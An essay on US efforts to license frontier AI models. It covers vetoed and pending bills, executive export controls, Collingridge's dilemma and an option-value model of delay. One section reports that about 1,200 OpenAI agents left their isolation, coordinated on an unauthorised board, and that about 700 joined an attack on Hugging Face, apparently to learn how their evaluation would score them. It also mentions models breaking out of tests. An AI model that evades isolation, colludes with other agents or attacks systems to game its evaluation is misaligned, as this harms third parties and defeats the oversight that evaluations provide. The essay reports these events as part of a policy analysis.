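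California's legislature came closer in 2024 with SB 1047. The bill would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, required safeguards with outside audits, and created a state Board of Frontier Models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", but objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53, which he signed a year later, does not let the state block a release.

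Federal policy was moving the other way. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the Trump administration replaced Biden's focus on safety with a drive to win the AI race and remove obstacles to it. Hawley and Blumenthal tried again in 2025 with a bill requiring government testing before release, which Biometric Update covered in *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill did not become law.

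### A licence without a statute

Then the administration began controlling releases itself. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces the change to April 2026, when Anthropic announced what its Mythos model could do in cyberattacks. On 2 June, Trump signed an order on frontier AI that explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, which forced Anthropic to withdraw both from public use. On 26 June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that officials had cleared a wider launch.

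The government thus took ten days to remove two models from the market and 12 to clear another. It could act quickly because it used powers it already had. But companies had no published standard to meet and no clear way to take a decision to court. The Center, a progressive think tank that opposes Trump on most issues, accepts that the controls on Mythos may have been justified, but objects that a president with such powers could secretly favour one company over another or demand changes to what models say.

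In August the administration completed a voluntary framework for frontier models but did not publish it. Smaller AI companies were unhappy about the secrecy, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026).

Trump and six companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The companies have until 31 December to hire outside auditors, and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors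 to ‘monitor model safety’*).

Voluntary testing lasts only as long as companies agree to it. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Anthropic chose not to submit Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute, at a time when Amodei was calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies.

### Three bills in December

Congress started with a much weaker proposal in June. A draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have blocked state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* explains that the draft relied on private audits of finished models and gave no agency a veto over their release. The Institute for Security and Technology warned that the ban on state laws could begin well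 before the federal tests existed, leaving neither state laws nor federal tests in force.

The same two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. By early December there were three serious bills, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare:

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Sen. Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Rep. Trahan (Democrat) |
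| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent organisations |
| Control over models | Approval required before release | Must meet government standards before internal or outside use | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |
| Limits on pace | None described | Agency can limit growth in capabilities or inputs | None described |
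| Stronger state laws | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The MONITOR Act is the clearest case of licensing. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect put the administration's current practice into law. The SAFE draft would go further by covering models that companies use only internally. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, require meaningful human oversight of AI development, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

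The earlier FRONTIER bill would have given officials 180 days to write the main rules, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The Commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days on a full one, and would have to defend the order if the company appealed. No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds, so the bill would have limited the kind of improvised control the administration used in June. Officials could raise the bill's compute threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it, though they would need to lower it if algorithms keep improving.

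Under the SAFE draft, emergency powers to halt a model would begin almost at once, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, most of it would take effect in July 2028. Lifland and colleagues expect that in 2027 there will be an AI that could replace a company's human researchers.

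In *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026), an investor's newsletter, Michael Parekh points out that Amodei's second essay on pacing proposes controls on training as well as release. An agency could stop a training run if a model's abilities had outgrown its safeguards, even without an imminent danger. Parekh calls this close to a licence to train.

### Collingridge's dilemma

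The dilemma that Amodei brings up comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the British scholar David Collingridge. While a technology is still easy to change, people don't know what harms it will cause. By the time they do, it has become part of the economy, and changing it is expensive and slow. Collingridge's example is an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the car's most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

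Because governments will often be wrong, Collingridge recommended choices whose mistakes they can discover quickly and correct cheaply. He did not conclude that they should always act early.

The first half of the dilemma fits AI fairly well. A licensing law written in 2023 would probably have required tests of chatbots for dangerous knowledge, and might not have covered groups of AI agents working together. SB 53 is much more recent, but its definition of a reportable incident did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face. The Centre for Future Generations fears that the EU has committed itself too soon to rules that may not match how AI develops. Early ignorance is a stronger argument against detailed tests than against building an agency, because an agency can hire experts and gain access to companies without knowing which danger will come first.

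The second half fits less well so far. In June the government removed two leading models from public use within days, which nobody could have done with the motor car. Closed models run on their developers' servers, so an order to one company is enough to withdraw them. Such an order doesn't work for models whose weights have been published. It will also cause more disruption as more hospitals, banks and public services depend on the models.

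### What waiting is worth

Economists have asked the same question about irreversible choices. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when its future value is uncertain. Flooding a valley for a reservoir, for example, cannot be undone. Preserving it keeps the choice open, which has a value of its own if people will learn something useful in the meantime.

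This argument can favour either side in AI policy. If a licensing system is hard to dismantle, officials have a reason to wait until they know they need it, but if the harm is irreversible, they have a reason to act before then.

Let K be the unrecoverable cost of a licensing system and p the chance that it turns out to be necessary. Suppose a year's wait would settle whether it is. If it is necessary, let q be the chance of an irreversible loss L during the year without it. Building now costs K. Waiting costs K only if the system proves necessary, but adds the risk of the loss, so its expected cost is p·(K + q·L). Waiting is cheaper if

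(1 − p)·K > p·q·L

The left side is the expected saving from not building a system that nobody needs. With p at 50% and a loss 1,000 times the cost of the system, waiting is cheaper only if q is below 0.1%. With p at 10%, the limit rises to 0.9%.

Because a licensing system takes time to build, putting off the decision removes protection from a later year. If building it takes two years, moving the decision from January 2027 to January 2028 leaves 2029 unprotected, while 2027 and 2028 are unprotected either way. The relevant value of q is therefore the one for 2029. If the danger doubles every year, that value is four times the one for 2027, so officials who judge by today's danger will wait too long.

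A statute and an agency would be harder to remove than Biden's executive order was, but a bad law could prevent a better one. In October the news site Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could end Congress's interest in stronger rules. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

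### Spending, reliance and lobbying

Delay can also strengthen opposition. Barnett describes two ways this could happen. People and businesses could come to depend on AI, and investors could commit money on the assumption that models will keep improving. AI companies could also grow richer and use their influence, including AI-generated persuasion, to resist limits.

None of these can compound for long the way infections do early in an epidemic. Investment is already too large a share of US output to keep doubling for long. Reliance may spread quickly at first, as firms copy competitors who use AI, but adoption slows once most firms use it. Reliance can still deepen after that, because a company that has dismissed its translators finds it harder to do without AI than one that has kept them.

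The money behind lobbying is still growing fast. Hashim and colleagues introduce a report predicting that AI spending on the 2028 elections will dwarf that of 2026. But opposition to the industry has grown too. The bipartisan draft in June would have blocked state AI laws for three years. The July version of FRONTIER would have blocked only those on transparency, auditing and incident reporting. A Senate draft in September would have let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also have banned state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). None of the three December bills overrides stronger state laws. The bills did not become weaker over those six months, as they should have if lobbying had been winning.

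The design of a licence affects how much resistance it meets. Barnett would let people keep using existing models, so that a limit on new ones takes nothing away from them. Parekh notes that, unlike a compute cap, a limit based on a model's abilities does not directly reduce demand for chips. Chipmakers and their investors therefore have less reason to fight it.

### After the break-in

Lawmakers were already paying more attention before the break-in at Hugging Face. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos's cyber abilities had moved her to support a bill, according to a commentary by LawAI, a legal research organisation.

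The break-in gave them a real case. In an investigation published in August, METR found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the evaluation would score them.

On 23 July Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would make developers keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems (Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Under the bill, the government could order a shutdown (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post about the FRONTIER Act, describes AI oversight as having been "somewhere between 'fringe issue' and 'bargaining chip'" only a week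 earlier. In November, Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also cited models that break out of tests and hack other companies.

Public worry alone did not lead Congress to pass a licensing law between 2022 and 2025. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was still 50% in 2025. Hashim and colleagues also report a new poll in which voters want the next president to support an AI slowdown. The incidents of 2026 seem to have made legislators feel they had to respond to the public's worry.

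The midterm elections then gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill. It would need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in each house to override a veto, and the SAFE draft has only one Republican sponsor. A strong law is more likely than it was in 2023, but far from certain.

American drug regulation followed a similar course. A bill to replace the weak law of 1906 reached Congress in 1933 and stalled for five years. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and within a year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. The Food and Drug Administration could begin reviewing drugs quickly because it already had chemists and inspectors, whereas an AI licensing agency would start with far less.

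Waiting for an incident therefore works only if there is enough time between the warning and the disaster to build the licensing system. Even if Congress passed the SAFE draft in January, most of its measures would take effect two years after the break-in, whereas Amodei feared a far worse attack within six to twelve months. If AI progress speeds up, less time will pass between warnings and disasters, but legislation will take as long as before.

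### Less time, more support

Suppose a licensing system takes 24 months from the start of a serious effort to full operation. If the window closes after W months, the system works for only W − 24 of them. The table compares an effort that started in January 2024 with one that starts in January 2027. The last column shows how much more likely to succeed the later effort must be to provide the same expected months of protection.

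| Window closes at the end of | Months of protection, 2024 start | Months of protection, 2027 start | Increase in chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 36 | 0 | No increase is enough |
| 2029 | 48 | 12 | Fourfold |
| 2032 | 84 | 48 | 1.75-fold |

For a window that closes at the end of 2029, someone who forgot that the project takes 24 months would compare 72 months with 36 and think that a doubling was enough. The same error affects the windows for automated research. If strong software feedback leaves a government only 20 months after full automation, a 24-month project that starts at full automation will finish four months too late.

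Counting every month equally overstates how much value licensing has lost to delay so far, because a late start loses the earliest months, when models are weakest. If the greatest danger comes just before the window closes, a system that arrives shortly before then keeps most of its value. Under that assumption, waiting since 2023 has probably made licensing more valuable if the window stays open into the 2030s, because the bills are now better and more likely to pass. If the window closes in 2028, the extra support comes too late for a full licensing system, and only emergency powers could be ready.

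Governments can shorten the time it takes to build the system without knowing which case they are in. Auditors who start work under the White House accord will gain experience that a licensing agency could use, even though the accord binds nobody. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could develop tests before any bill passes. If this early work cut the build time from 24 months to 12, an effort starting in January 2027 would provide protection for the last year of a window that closes at the end of 2028, instead of finishing too late to provide any.
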